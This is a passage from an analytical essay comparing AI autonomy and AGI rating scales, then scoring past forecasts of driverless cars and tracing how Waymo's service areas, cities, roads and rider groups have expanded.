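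*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts SAE's levels into a scale based on the agent's tasks. An agent at A.1 can do a single task by itself, at A.2 a range of tasks, and at A.3 most tasks, with a person's input on critical decisions. At A.4 it can do all tasks by itself "in certain circumstances", and at A.5 it needs no oversight. A.4 doesn't specify those circumstances, which is also the main omission in SAE's scale. The scale also mixes the number of tasks with the amount of supervision.

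Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also give breadth a separate scale. They think the split between narrow and general is too coarse for reasonable forecasts of an agent's impact, so they use five levels above zero, from a single task (G.1) to every cognitive task people can do (G.5). Two further scales cover how complex an agent's goals are and how much it can affect its surroundings, which may be simulated, physical or reachable only through people.

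Each system gets one rating for generality (G) and one for autonomy (A). ChatGPT-3.5 is at G.3 and A.2, while Waymo's car is less general but more autonomous, at G.2 and A.4. AlphaGo gets G.1 and A.3, partly because people had to start and end its games, so a rating can depend heavily on what the raters count as supervision. Two ratings are more informative to a forecaster than one number, but G.2 includes any closely related set of tasks, whether board games or driving, so Waymo could open in a hundred more cities without changing its ratings.

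In *Separating Capability from Permission* (July 2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil argue that scales like SAE's combine what a system can do with what people permit it to do. They use a separate scale for each. Capability runs from C1, a model or tool that gives results when somebody calls on it, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. Permission runs from A1, where a person does the work and calls on the agent for small tasks, to A5, where people only set policies. Reviewers first judge the system's capability, which limits the permission it can have, and then lower the permission until they find the risk acceptable.

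The group describes two systems in use at the company. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out the whole repair, so they rate it C4, but they run it at A3, under supervision, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who have about 20,000 field reports to review each year. It is capable of C3 but runs at A2, where it only gives advice, because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well. Anyone who forecast either system's autonomy from its capability would have overestimated what it would do alone. These two examples, rated by the people who devised the scales, show that such gaps exist, but not that the method prevents accidents.

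Zheng and colleagues' limit on how much autonomy a system may be given is harder to defend. Their table allows a C1 system no more than A1, yet they also write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly constrained scope. The second statement is more plausible, and Feng and colleagues agree with it. How much autonomy a given capability can support depends on the domain. Airport shuttles, for instance, are simple machines, but they need no driver on a route closed off by barriers.

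| Scale | What it ranks | Whether it states a domain |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, performance | Skill compared with people | Only as "narrow" or "general" |
| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | The AI's role beside a person | No, though it gives example tasks |
| OpenAI's stages | A mixture of abilities, working time and scale | No |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | In the proposed certificate, not in the level |
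| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, impact, goal complexity and breadth, each separately | Only as broad types of task and environment |
| Zheng and colleagues | Capability and permission, separately | Not in the levels, but each permission applies to one application |

Anyone who predicts "Level 3 AI" should also name the scale, because Level 3 can mean an expert, a collaborator, an agent that works for days, or an agent whose user acts as a consultant. Morris and colleagues instead use "consultant" for the AI's role, at their second autonomy level.

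### From tiers to profiles

Several researchers have since replaced the single tier with a list of separate abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human ability tests, and make each worth up to 10 points, so an AGI scores 100. They scored two OpenAI models this way.

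| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points GPT-5 lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
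| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

Both models are old now, but their scores show how a total can mislead a forecaster. The total score rose by 30 points in about two years, so a straight line would reach 100 in roughly three more. That projection looks doubtful given the separate scores. A third of the gain came from reading, writing and mathematics, where GPT-5 already had full marks. Of the 43 points it lacked, 23 were in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, none of which had improved. Progress could also be faster than the projection, since a single good method for storing memories might add 10 points at once.

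Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system could score 90 with a zero for memory storage, a kind of amnesia that would severely limit its usefulness. They recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total, and accept that other weights would be reasonable. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), a response to the definition, discusses its use of the arithmetic mean, which lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would instead give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero, because both have a zero for memory storage. Neither average is very useful to someone whose job requires only four of the ten abilities.

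The definition is a more specific target for forecasts than "Competent AGI" because it lists the abilities and gives sample questions for each. A forecast that uses it still needs a named judge, because Hendrycks and colleagues did not produce a fixed test that a computer could mark. They expect people to try the tasks on a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and to publish their own estimates. Two careful graders could disagree by a few points, which would matter to anyone who had bet on a particular score.

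Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. A model that cannot store new memories can reread an entire codebase each time it starts work, and one that misremembers facts can search for them. They think such workarounds give a false impression of generality and will fail on jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience. For shorter jobs, though, a workaround can still widen a system's operational domain, because an employer may not care whether the system remembered the code or reread it if the work is good and the cost is acceptable.

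Google DeepMind's researchers treat tools differently in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together and because people will use the system as a whole. They admit that this is a little like calling somebody more intelligent for having a calculator. A chatbot with a built-in search engine might do well on memory in their framework, while Hendrycks and colleagues would still count its poor recall as a weakness.

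The framework, dated March 2026, has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers would give an AI system a wide range of tasks that its developers had not seen, then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. For each faculty, they would plot the share of those adults that the system outperformed.

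This scale differs from that of Morris and colleagues, who compare AI with skilled adults. A program that plays chess slightly better than a beginner might beat most people who have finished school, but few of those who play chess. It would be above the median on this scale but below it on theirs, so a forecast has to name the sample as well as the percentile.

The framework has no overall pass mark. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it, though the researchers would want further tests before drawing conclusions from that. They plotted only hypothetical systems because many of the tests they needed did not yet exist. When Google announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, it offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive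 functions and social cognition, the five faculties where it saw the largest gaps.

### Faculties and operational domains

These profiles replace one number with ten, each scoring a faculty that only contributes to performance. They don't specify the job, the conditions or the standard that make up an operational domain, so they don't provide the domain forecasts that levels lack.

An insurer might want an AI system to settle claims for broken windows. The system would need perception to examine the customer's photographs, memory to follow the correspondence, reasoning to apply the policy, and metacognition to notice when a claim is unusual enough to pass to a person. The insurer would also have to know how blurred a photograph can be, which languages the system handles, whether it can use the customer database, and how many wrong payments it makes in a thousand, none of which a cognitive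 profile measures directly.

Percentiles don't supply the standard either, because they only compare the system with people. The 60th percentile may be more than enough for sorting letters by department, which almost any adult can do, but far too low for checking the dose of a dangerous drug, where a hospital would not accept a typical adult's error rate.

DeepMind's researchers expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the faculties in their framework to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but they don't say which tasks. They don't take strong faculties as proof that a system can do a particular job, so they insist that anyone who plans to use it for that job test it on the whole job from beginning to end. They recommend those tests, rather than the cognitive ones, for predicting economic effects. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly say that their score does not directly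 predict automation. They also define several kinds of AI by what they could do, such as carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or conducting AI research without people, and note that some of these could arrive before AGI.

A profile can still improve a forecast about a domain by identifying weaknesses that could matter there. If a model scores zero for storing memories, a forecaster should doubt that it will soon make a good tutor for a child over a whole school year, since it would need to remember in June the mistakes the child made in September. The forecaster would then check whether the model could keep notes and would use them.

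## Forecasts of self-driving cars and how they turned out

Companies have announced dates for driverless cars since at least 2013. Most of the dates have passed, and the cars usually came late or not at all. Some announcements specified an SAE level, some a place or kind of road, and some neither, so comparing them is a rough test of whether naming the domain makes a forecast better.

### What the companies promised

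In August 2013 Nissan (2013) announced that it would be ready with "multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles by 2020". The announcement did not specify a level of autonomy or a kind of road. Nissan's demonstration car could change lanes and avoid collisions on a highway, but the company also promised "true independence and mobility" to old and disabled people, who would need a car that could drive itself nearly everywhere. Nissan's chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, later redefined the target twice. In July 2014, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nissan's driverless car*, he said that Nissan would launch a car for highway traffic jams in 2016 and one that could handle several lanes in 2018, and that the car planned for 2020 would not be fully autonomous. Fortune (2016) reported that by January 2016 he was saying Nissan would be able to make a fully self-driving car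 by 2020, though whether regulators would allow it was a separate question.

In July 2016 the chipmaker Intel announced that it, BMW and the camera company Mobileye would bring "highly and fully automated driving" into series production by 2021, on highways and in cities (Intel, 2016). Drivers would take their eyes off the road at Level 3 and their minds off it at Level 4, and at Level 5 the car would need no driver inside. This description was broad enough to cover both a traffic-jam feature and a driverless taxi fleet. The companies also misread the scale, because a Level 4 car can travel without a driver too.

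Ford made a more careful forecast in August 2016, promising a car in commercial operation in 2021. Ford's page about the plan said the car would be SAE Level 4, have no steering wheel or pedals, and be used for ride-hailing or ride-sharing in "geo-fenced areas", meaning zones with a digital boundary that the car does not cross. *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) reported that private buyers would have to wait longer. The plan gave nearly all the detail SAE could have asked for, except perhaps the name of a city.

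General Motors (GM) told investors in November 2017 that it would launch robotaxi fleets in several dense cities in 2019. The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019* quotes GM's president, Dan Ammann, as saying that at the current rate of progress the company would be ready for "the most complex environments". Earlier that month, Waymo (2017) announced that some of its cars were driving in part of the Phoenix area with nobody in the driver's seat, and that it would invite members of the public to ride in them "over the next few months".

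Elon Musk made a much bolder forecast in April 2019. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* quotes him telling Tesla's investors that by the following year "we will have over a million robo taxis on the road". The Verge Today adds that the cars would be Level 5, with no geofence. Musk conceded that regulators would not approve them everywhere by then, but he was confident that some regulators would. Most of the million would be customers' own cars, which would join the service after a software update.

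### Two sceptics

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them publicly every year since. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that they held up pretty well and were, if anything, too optimistic. His driving predictions describe services and their operating conditions and don't mention autonomy levels. He expected no driverless taxi service in a major American city before 2021, even with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours. He expected such services to reach ten major cities no earlier than 2025, and 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028. A service that could pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked, even within a restricted area, would come no earlier than 2032.

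A forecast of "no earlier than 2021" is equally correct whether the service opens in 2021 or in 2061, so a forecaster who uses that phrase is safest choosing a late year. Only one of the 18 rows in Brooks's table about cars, which includes flying and electric ones, gives a year by which something must happen. In that row, Brooks predicted that by 2031 some major city would ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area. In mid-2026, Brooks described that expectation as "in grave danger" in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Even so, anyone who planned around Brooks's dates in 2018 would have done better than someone who believed Ford or GM.

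Other sceptics were less specific. *NewsWire* (2021), published by the investment research firm Hedgeye, cites its author's 2016 prediction that no fully autonomous vehicle would reach "the general marketplace for two decades at a minimum".

### The record

The table compares fifteen forecasts with events up to early December 2026. A plus sign means the event came later than the forecast, and a minus sign means it came earlier. If a forecast gives only a year as its deadline, the error is measured from the end of that year.

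| Date | Forecast | Level named | Domain named | Outcome | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2013 | Nissan: several "Autonomous Drive" models by 2020 | No | No | Unclear, since Nissan did not define the term | Cannot be computed |
| Dec 2015 | Metaculus users: 35% chance of fully autonomous cars by 2018 | No | No | Did not happen | Brier score 0.12 |
| Jul 2016 | BMW, Intel and Mobileye: highly and fully automated driving in production by 2021 | 3 to 5 | Highways and cities | Missed | Depends on the level |
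| Aug 2016 | Ford: driverless ride-hailing in 2021 | 4 | Geofenced areas, no city | Missed | +4.9 so far |
| 2016 | Hedgeye: nothing fully autonomous on the general market for 20 years | No | No | Wrong if Waymo's Phoenix taxis count | −16, or still open |
| Nov 2017 | Waymo: driverless rides for the public within "the next few months" | No | Part of the Phoenix area | Selected riders from summer 2019 | About +1 |
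| Nov 2017 | GM: robotaxi fleets in 2019 | No | Dense cities, none named | In several cities by 2023, then closed | Under +4 |
| Jan 2018 | Brooks: no driverless taxis in a major US city before 2021, even with fixed stops | No | Yes | Right, unless Waymo's opening in October 2020 counts | 0 or −0.2 |
| Jan 2018 | Brooks: none with free choice of stops before 2032 | No | Yes | Apparently in San Francisco by 2024, but Brooks disputes it | About −8, or still open |
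| Apr 2019 | Musk: Tesla robotaxis in some places in 2020 | 5 | Wherever regulators agree | Public rides without safety staff in Austin from January 2026 | +5 |
| Apr 2019 | Musk: over a million of them in 2020 | 5 | Wherever regulators agree | Missed by a very long way | +5.9 so far |
| 2022 | Metaculus users: 1% chance of rush-hour rides from Oakland to San Francisco on 1 January 2024 | No | Yes | Did not happen | Brier score 0.0001 |
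| By Jan 2025 | Waymo: two more US cities in 2025 | No | Austin and Atlanta | Met | 0 |
| 2025 | Musk: 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | No | Austin | Missed | Over +0.4 |
| Jan 2026 | Brooks: Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel is years away | No | No, but a named vehicle | In Austin and Dallas by December 2026 | At least −1 |

Tesla has fallen far short of the million robotaxis Musk forecast. At the end of November 2026, Texas had 1,107 of Tesla's two-seat Cybercabs on its register, according to Hale (2026) in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*. That is about 0.1% of a million, and riders had spotted fewer than half of them on the road. The Cybercab is also evidence against Brooks's forecast. He wrote in January 2026 that Tesla was "years away from any realistic deployment" of a taxi with no driver's controls, but by 2 December the Cybercab was operating in Austin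 and Dallas and was due in Miami the following week, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

### Did naming a place help?

The companies that named a city came closer to their target dates. Waymo was about a year late in Phoenix and on time in Austin and Atlanta, while Ford, GM and Musk missed their earlier targets by several years. But the promises about named cities had much shorter deadlines, which left less room for a large error.

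We can allow for this by dividing the time each event took by the time the forecaster had given it. If "a few months" means six, Waymo took more than three times as long as it had promised in Phoenix. GM took at most three times as long, Ford has taken nearly twice as long and still hasn't delivered what it forecast, and Musk took four times as long to open a service in one city. By this measure, Waymo's forecast looks no better than the others. Four cases can't establish much, but they suggest that naming Phoenix made Waymo's promise easier to check without improving its estimate of the time needed.

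Musk's targets for 2025 named specific cities, but Tesla missed them. Besides the 500 cars in Austin, Musk wanted the service in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of the year. Brooks found that Tesla had extended it to none of them, and that in November Musk had reduced the Austin target to a doubling of the fleet, or about 60 cars. The following June, 刘 (2026) reported in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务*, an article in a Chinese business newspaper, that Tesla had 42 robotaxis registered in all of Texas, with about 20 running unsupervised. Tesla had also withdrawn 158 cars with safety staff from the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone who counted cars with safety staff might say that Musk had met the San Francisco target, so even a forecast that lists cities can be open to dispute.

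A forecaster who names conditions also has to guess which of them will be hard to meet. Brooks expected driverless services with fixed stops at least a decade before ones that let riders choose their stops, but by the end of 2024 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, as Brooks admitted, "looks and feels like" the more flexible kind. He still won't concede that his prediction was wrong. He objects that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house. His larger objection is that remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck, which he thinks falls short of Level 4. SAE's definitions allow such advice, and Brooks's prediction did not mention remote staff, though he says that in 2018 everybody understood "driverless" to exclude them.

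Brooks has applied a looser standard to his prediction about 50 cities. In mid-2026 he agreed to count services with remote staff, though not cars with a safety driver in a front seat, and still declared himself right 18 months early. Waymo had five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. Relaxing a condition is good practice when it makes one's own forecast harder to satisfy. But if Brooks applied the same standard to his prediction about free choice of stops, that prediction would probably already be wrong by about eight years.

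Broad pessimistic forecasts also turned out wrong, at least on an ordinary reading. The Hedgeye newsletter took credit for its forecast in June 2021, but two months earlier TechTalks' *Waymo’s new leadership & the future of self-driving cars* (2021) had quoted Waymo's departing chief executive on a fully autonomous service "open to all" in its part of Phoenix. Hedgeye can reply that nobody could buy such a car, but "general marketplace" doesn't obviously exclude taxis. In January 2024, Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) suggested that the sceptics were "ultimately validated" when authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. GM's robotaxi company, Cruise, did stop operating, but Waymo continued, and within a year Brooks was riding in its cars and considering how to score them.

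### One set of facts, two verdicts

John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, gave seemingly opposite answers about whether self-driving cars had arrived. In November 2017, he told a conference in Lisbon that "fully self-driving cars are here" (Said, 2017, *Look, Ma, No Driver! Waymo Robot Cars In Arizona Go Fully Autonomous*). A year later, he said that the technology would not be ubiquitous for decades and would always have constraints (Bloomberg News, 2018, *Self-driving cars won't be the norm for decades*).

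Krafcik had not changed his mind between the two events. Jalopnik's *Autonomous Cars Should Be Ready for Snow* quotes him as saying at the later one that driverless cars were "truly here", alongside the remark about constraints. In Lisbon he was describing cars with an empty driver's seat in one part of Arizona. The Hustle's *Waymo wins the self-driving car race… kinda* lists the limits the slogan left out: a geofence of 100 square miles, rides only for people in Waymo's early rider programme, and an employee in the back seat. In 2018 he was talking about driving everywhere, which Waymo had never promised. Fortune (2017) had reported in January 2017 that the company was aiming for Level 4, in certain places or weather.

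Krafcik also told CNN Business (2018) that Level 5 was a "somewhat unreasonable expectation", and that it was unnecessary because people so rarely drive from San Francisco to Santiago, Chile. Nobody can complete that drive, because no road connects Panama and Colombia. SAE would not require a Level 5 car to do it, so Krafcik was rejecting a stricter definition of Level 5 than SAE's.

Two people who had bet on whether self-driving cars would "arrive" by the end of 2018 could both have quoted him to the judge. The answer depends on what counts as arrival:

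| What counts as arrival | When it happened |
|---|---|
| One trip on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat | 2015 |
| Regular test drives without anybody there | By November 2017 |
| Rides for selected members of the public | Summer 2019 |
| Rides for anybody, in one part of the Phoenix area | Between October 2020 and April 2021 |
| The same, with no remote staff to advise the car | Not yet |
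| A car that can drive wherever a skilled person could | Not yet |

Companies now argue about who is winning in much the same way. In October 2026 Musk declared victory over Waymo. Tesla's robotaxis had covered more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week, but Waymo was driving seven times as many miles nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Total mileage isn't a reliable measure either. Tesla announced one million unsupervised miles on 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*) and ten million autonomous miles on 2 December. Kothari could not tell whether the larger figure included miles with a supervisor.

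### Why the companies were late

Ford's forecast named Level 4 and described it properly, GM's named no level, and both missed, which suggests that level language did not cause the delays. The levels did confuse people about what was coming. BMW and its partners got Level 5 wrong, and CNN Business told its readers that a Level 3 driver must always pay attention, which is the rule for Level 2. But confusion about Level 5 can't explain why Ford never opened a geofenced taxi service, and the levels didn't confuse everybody. In *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy*, an interview with Ackerman, Pratt said that nobody was close to true Level 5. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Masterminds Behind Toyota's Self-Driving Cars*, he suspected that Level 4 would reach cities through limits on geography, weather, traffic and speed. Waymo has since spread within roughly those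 kinds of limits, but Pratt gave no date, so the timing of his forecast can't be scored.

Commercial incentives are a better explanation. GM was addressing investors, and Insurance Journal's *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019* (2017) reports that Ammann said each car could bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its lifetime, when GM was collecting about $30,000 per vehicle. Musk was also addressing investors, though Tesla's shares fell 3.9% that day, according to Fortune (2019).

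Brooks has also collected twenty predictions by executives, eighteen of which had fallen due by the end of 2025. By his count not one came true. If the executives had chosen dates they had an even chance of meeting, and the outcomes were independent, the probability of eighteen misses would be

(1/2)¹⁸ ≈ 1 in 262,000.

The same technical problems delayed everyone, so the outcomes were not independent, and Brooks uses the collection to show how strong the hype was. Even so, the run of misses is hard to reconcile with honest central estimates. The dates look more like targets, which a chief executive may deliberately set early to hurry the engineers. Forecasters with no cars to sell were not similarly optimistic. Metaculus users thought fully autonomous cars by 2018 were unlikely, and where Brooks and Hedgeye erred, they were too pessimistic. These forecasters also had incentives, since a sceptic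 can build a reputation on bold claims.

Even an honest engineer could have underrated rare events. Raj Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon University objected to Musk's timetable on these grounds in The Christian Science Monitor's *Musk plans to roll out fully self-driving Tesla next year*: "in the real world, crazy things happen". By November 2017 Waymo had driven 3.5 million autonomous miles on public roads. Suppose some dangerous situation comes up once every 10 million miles, at random. The expected number of encounters by then would have been 0.35, and the chance of having met none at all would have been

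e^(−0.35) ≈ 0.70.

There was a 70% chance that Waymo's cars had never encountered a situation that arises about once every 10 million miles. Over the 200 million miles they have now driven, they would have encountered it about 20 times. There may be thousands of such situations, and a company discovers many of them only after it has announced a date. Krafcik said in 2018, "You don't know what you don't know".

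Some of these situations are too odd for anyone to have listed in advance. In late 2025 Brooks stood in front of a Waymo on a steep San Francisco street to stop it squeezing past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load hanging off the back. The car tried three times before it turned round, probably with help from a person. A month later a power cut darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some of them sent requests for staff to confirm this, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies came late and cars blocked the junctions. Any one car could have handled a dark signal, so engineers who tested the cars one at a time might well have missed the problem.

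Regulation explains less of the delay than the companies' caveats suggest. Waymo's cars were already driving legally in Arizona without a driver when it promised public rides there, and the rides still came a year late. Musk expected finished software by the middle of 2020 and approval in a few states by the end of that year. Six years later, as 刘's report notes, he was waiting for a new version of the software before expanding the fleet. Regulators did matter for Cruise, whose service stopped in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along the road and the company was not fully open about its safety problems. But GM's target was 2019, so the intervention came far too late to explain why it missed that target. Regulatory delays are also hard to separate from technical ones, because officials are slower to approve cars that crash. Vanian (2017) quotes Ammann as saying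 that safety would decide when GM took the driver out.

### What the record cannot separate

The fifteen forecasts are mostly well-known statements by American companies and their critics, not a random sample. People tend to remember a promise because it failed spectacularly, so a firm that quietly opened a shuttle route on schedule is unlikely to be included. The forecasts are also not independent, since three come from Brooks, three from Musk and two from Waymo. If each of Musk's six other cities for 2025 had its own row, forecasts that name places would look much worse.

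The wording of a forecast also depends on who makes it and when. Waymo runs taxis, so it talks about cities, while carmakers sell cars and tend to talk about what a given car will do. In 2013 no company was close enough to a driverless service to say where it would operate. By 2025 Waymo could name Austin and Atlanta because it had operated elsewhere for years and knew what opening in a city involved. A company may name a place because it is nearly ready to open there. If so, the name is a sign that the forecast is likely to come true, but adding a city to a vague forecast would not make it more accurate.

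Alexandre Bayen, a specialist interviewed by The Wall Street Journal, thinks that promising full autonomy by a given time usually creates unrealistic expectations, because the technology develops incrementally. The record is consistent with that, but it is equally consistent with eager companies making vague promises and being just as wrong if they made precise ones. An experiment could test these explanations by asking randomly chosen forecasters about the same development, described to some as a level of autonomy and to others as a named service. No such experiment on driving forecasts seems to exist.

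## How driverless services widened and where they shrank

Waymo's cars were at Level 4 in 2019, when they carried a few hundred invited passengers around the Phoenix suburbs. They are still at Level 4 now that anyone with a phone can hail one in about a dozen cities. The expansion was entirely in their operational domain, which widened faster in some respects than in others.

| Part of the domain | Phoenix area, 2017 to 2020 | All of Waymo, late 2026 |
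|---|---|---|
| Area | About 100 square miles | At least 1,840 square miles |
| Cities | One | At least 15 |
| Roads | Ordinary streets | Ordinary streets, and freeways in some cities |
| Weather | Mostly desert weather | Also fog and freezing temperatures, with restrictions for floods |
| Airports | None | Several, including Phoenix, San José and San Antonio |
| Riders | Invited, then existing customers | Anyone in most cities, and teenagers in two |

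### Area and cities

At first, Waymo grew by enlarging its zones. In May 2023 it doubled its Phoenix area to 180 square miles and joined its separate downtown and eastern suburban territories (Waymo, 2023). In August 2024 it added three communities just south of San Francisco and a handful of Los Angeles neighbourhoods (Waymo, *Expanding destinations for San Francisco and Los Angeles riders*, 2024).

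Joining two zones can matter more than enlarging either. Suppose each zone contains 20% of a region's trip starts and 20% of its destinations, and that where a trip starts doesn't affect where it ends. If cars can't cross between the zones, the service can cover 0.2² + 0.2² = 8% of trips. Joining the zones raises that to 0.4² = 16%, with hardly any new territory. Most trips are short, so the actual gain is smaller, but square miles are still a poor measure of the share of trips a service can cover.

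On 1 September 2026 Waymo began taking public riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reports Bloomberg's figures for each city. Most of these figures are minimums, so the densities in the last column are rough.

| City | Cars | Square miles | Cars per square mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco area | 1,200 | 330 | 3.6 |
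| Los Angeles | 900 | 120 | 7.5 |
| Phoenix | 500 | 350 | 1.4 |
| Austin | 300 | 150 | 2.0 |
| Atlanta | 200 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Miami | 200 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Nashville | 100 | 60 | 1.7 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Orlando | 50 | 60 | 0.8 |
| Houston | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| San Antonio and Denver | Dozens each | 60 each | Unclear |
| San Diego and Tampa | Dozens each | 50 each | Unclear |

The areas add up to about 1,590 square miles. Without the three new cities they total 1,430, which matches the "over 1,400 square miles across 11 cities" that Waymo announced before the summer's football World Cup. So over the summer Waymo grew almost entirely by opening new cities. In late October it expanded in cities it already served. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported that it was enlarging its zones in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego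 and the San Francisco Bay Area within about a week. These additions bring the total to roughly 1,840 square miles, a little less than the land area of Delaware, excluding Las Vegas, which opened in September.

Anyone keeping such a tally from news reports could easily count the same expansion twice. On 17 November, The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026) reported that the San Diego zone had grown by 80%, or about 40 square miles. It named the same neighbourhoods as Lambert's October article, so both probably described the same expansion.

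Even the number of cities Waymo serves depends on how they are counted. Herger's article of 1 September gives 13 metropolitan areas in one sentence, lists 14, and then says there are "actually 15", because San José is inside the San Francisco zone. Two weeks later, Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*, described a launch that would bring Waymo's own count to 15, while Herger (2026), in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, counted 16. A forecast of "16 cities by October" would have had to specify whether San José counts as a separate city.

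### Roads, weather, airports and riders

Waymo began taking members of the public on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area in November 2025, six years after it began driving them on ordinary streets. For more than a year before the freeway launch, only employees and their guests could ride on freeways, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*.

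According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), its cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures by October 2025, but the company was still working on snow. It treats snow as a range of conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout, and tests for them on public roads, closed tracks and in simulation. Even after a system passes these tests, Waymo sets rules for when its cars may operate in local conditions, so the area served in a snowy city can be smaller in January than in September.

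Driverless services have added airports one at a time. Phoenix's was the first major airport and San José's was the second. San Antonio's was added in October 2026. Service to some airports also depends on other parts of the domain, such as freeways. When Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026, SFist (2026) pointed out that riders could no longer take the freeway to San Francisco's airport over a holiday weekend.

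The zone can also depend on who is riding. In September 2026 Waymo let 13- to 17-year-olds in Nashville ride alone using accounts linked to a parent's account, as it already did in Phoenix. They could travel within 50 of the Nashville zone's approximately 60 square miles.

### The gates in one city

Waymo introduces its service to a city in stages, each of which opens it to more people or adds more kinds of trip. Its announcements about Dallas show most of these stages.

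| Gate in Dallas | Date |
|---|---|
| Test drives | By June 2025 |
| Driverless rides for people on an interest list | February 2026 |
| Driverless rides for everyone | 4 August 2026 |
| Driverless tests at Love Field airport | Under way on 4 August 2026 |
| Driverless tests on freeways | "Soon" after 4 August 2026 |
| Public rides to the airport and on freeways | No date given |

Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that nearly 150,000 people had ridden in Dallas before the service opened to everyone. It describes driverless freeway tests as the final step before public freeway rides. At least four dates could therefore count as the arrival of robotaxis in Dallas, and service to Love Field, which has not started, would add a fifth.

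Waymo has moved through the stages of launch faster in later cities. In Phoenix, it took more than a year and a half to go from running cars with no one in the driver's seat to carrying its first public riders. In July 2026, it announced that employees would soon start driverless rides in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. It gave no timetable for admitting the public (Quartz, 2026), but all four cities had public riders within ten weeks. The wait between admitting the first public riders and opening the service to everyone also shrank.

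| City | First public riders without staff in the car | Open to everyone | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix area | Summer 2019 | Between October 2020 and April 2021 | 14 to 22 months |
| Dallas | February 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
| Houston | February 2026 | 20 August 2026 | About 6 months |
| Nashville | April 2026 | 25 June 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| San Diego and Tampa | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 6 weeks |

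The table slightly understates waits in the newest cities because it includes only those where the wait has ended. Denver began on the same day as San Diego and Tampa, but Waymo's October announcement opening those two to everyone did not include Denver, so its wait was longer than six weeks. Interest lists also serve partly to ration cars. Waymo can end one early in a city where few people want rides, or keep one going even when the cars drive well. The shorter waits are therefore good evidence that Waymo has become quicker at opening cities, but weaker evidence that the driving has become easier to transfer between them.

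Driverless services are opening in new cities faster, but not every stage of expansion has sped up. A forecaster who assumed from San Diego that six weeks is now normal would have badly underestimated the wait for freeway service in Dallas.

### How fast the domain is growing

If a quantity grows at a steady percentage rate, from A₁ to A₂ over a time Δt, it doubles every

T = Δt · ln 2 / ln(A₂/A₁).

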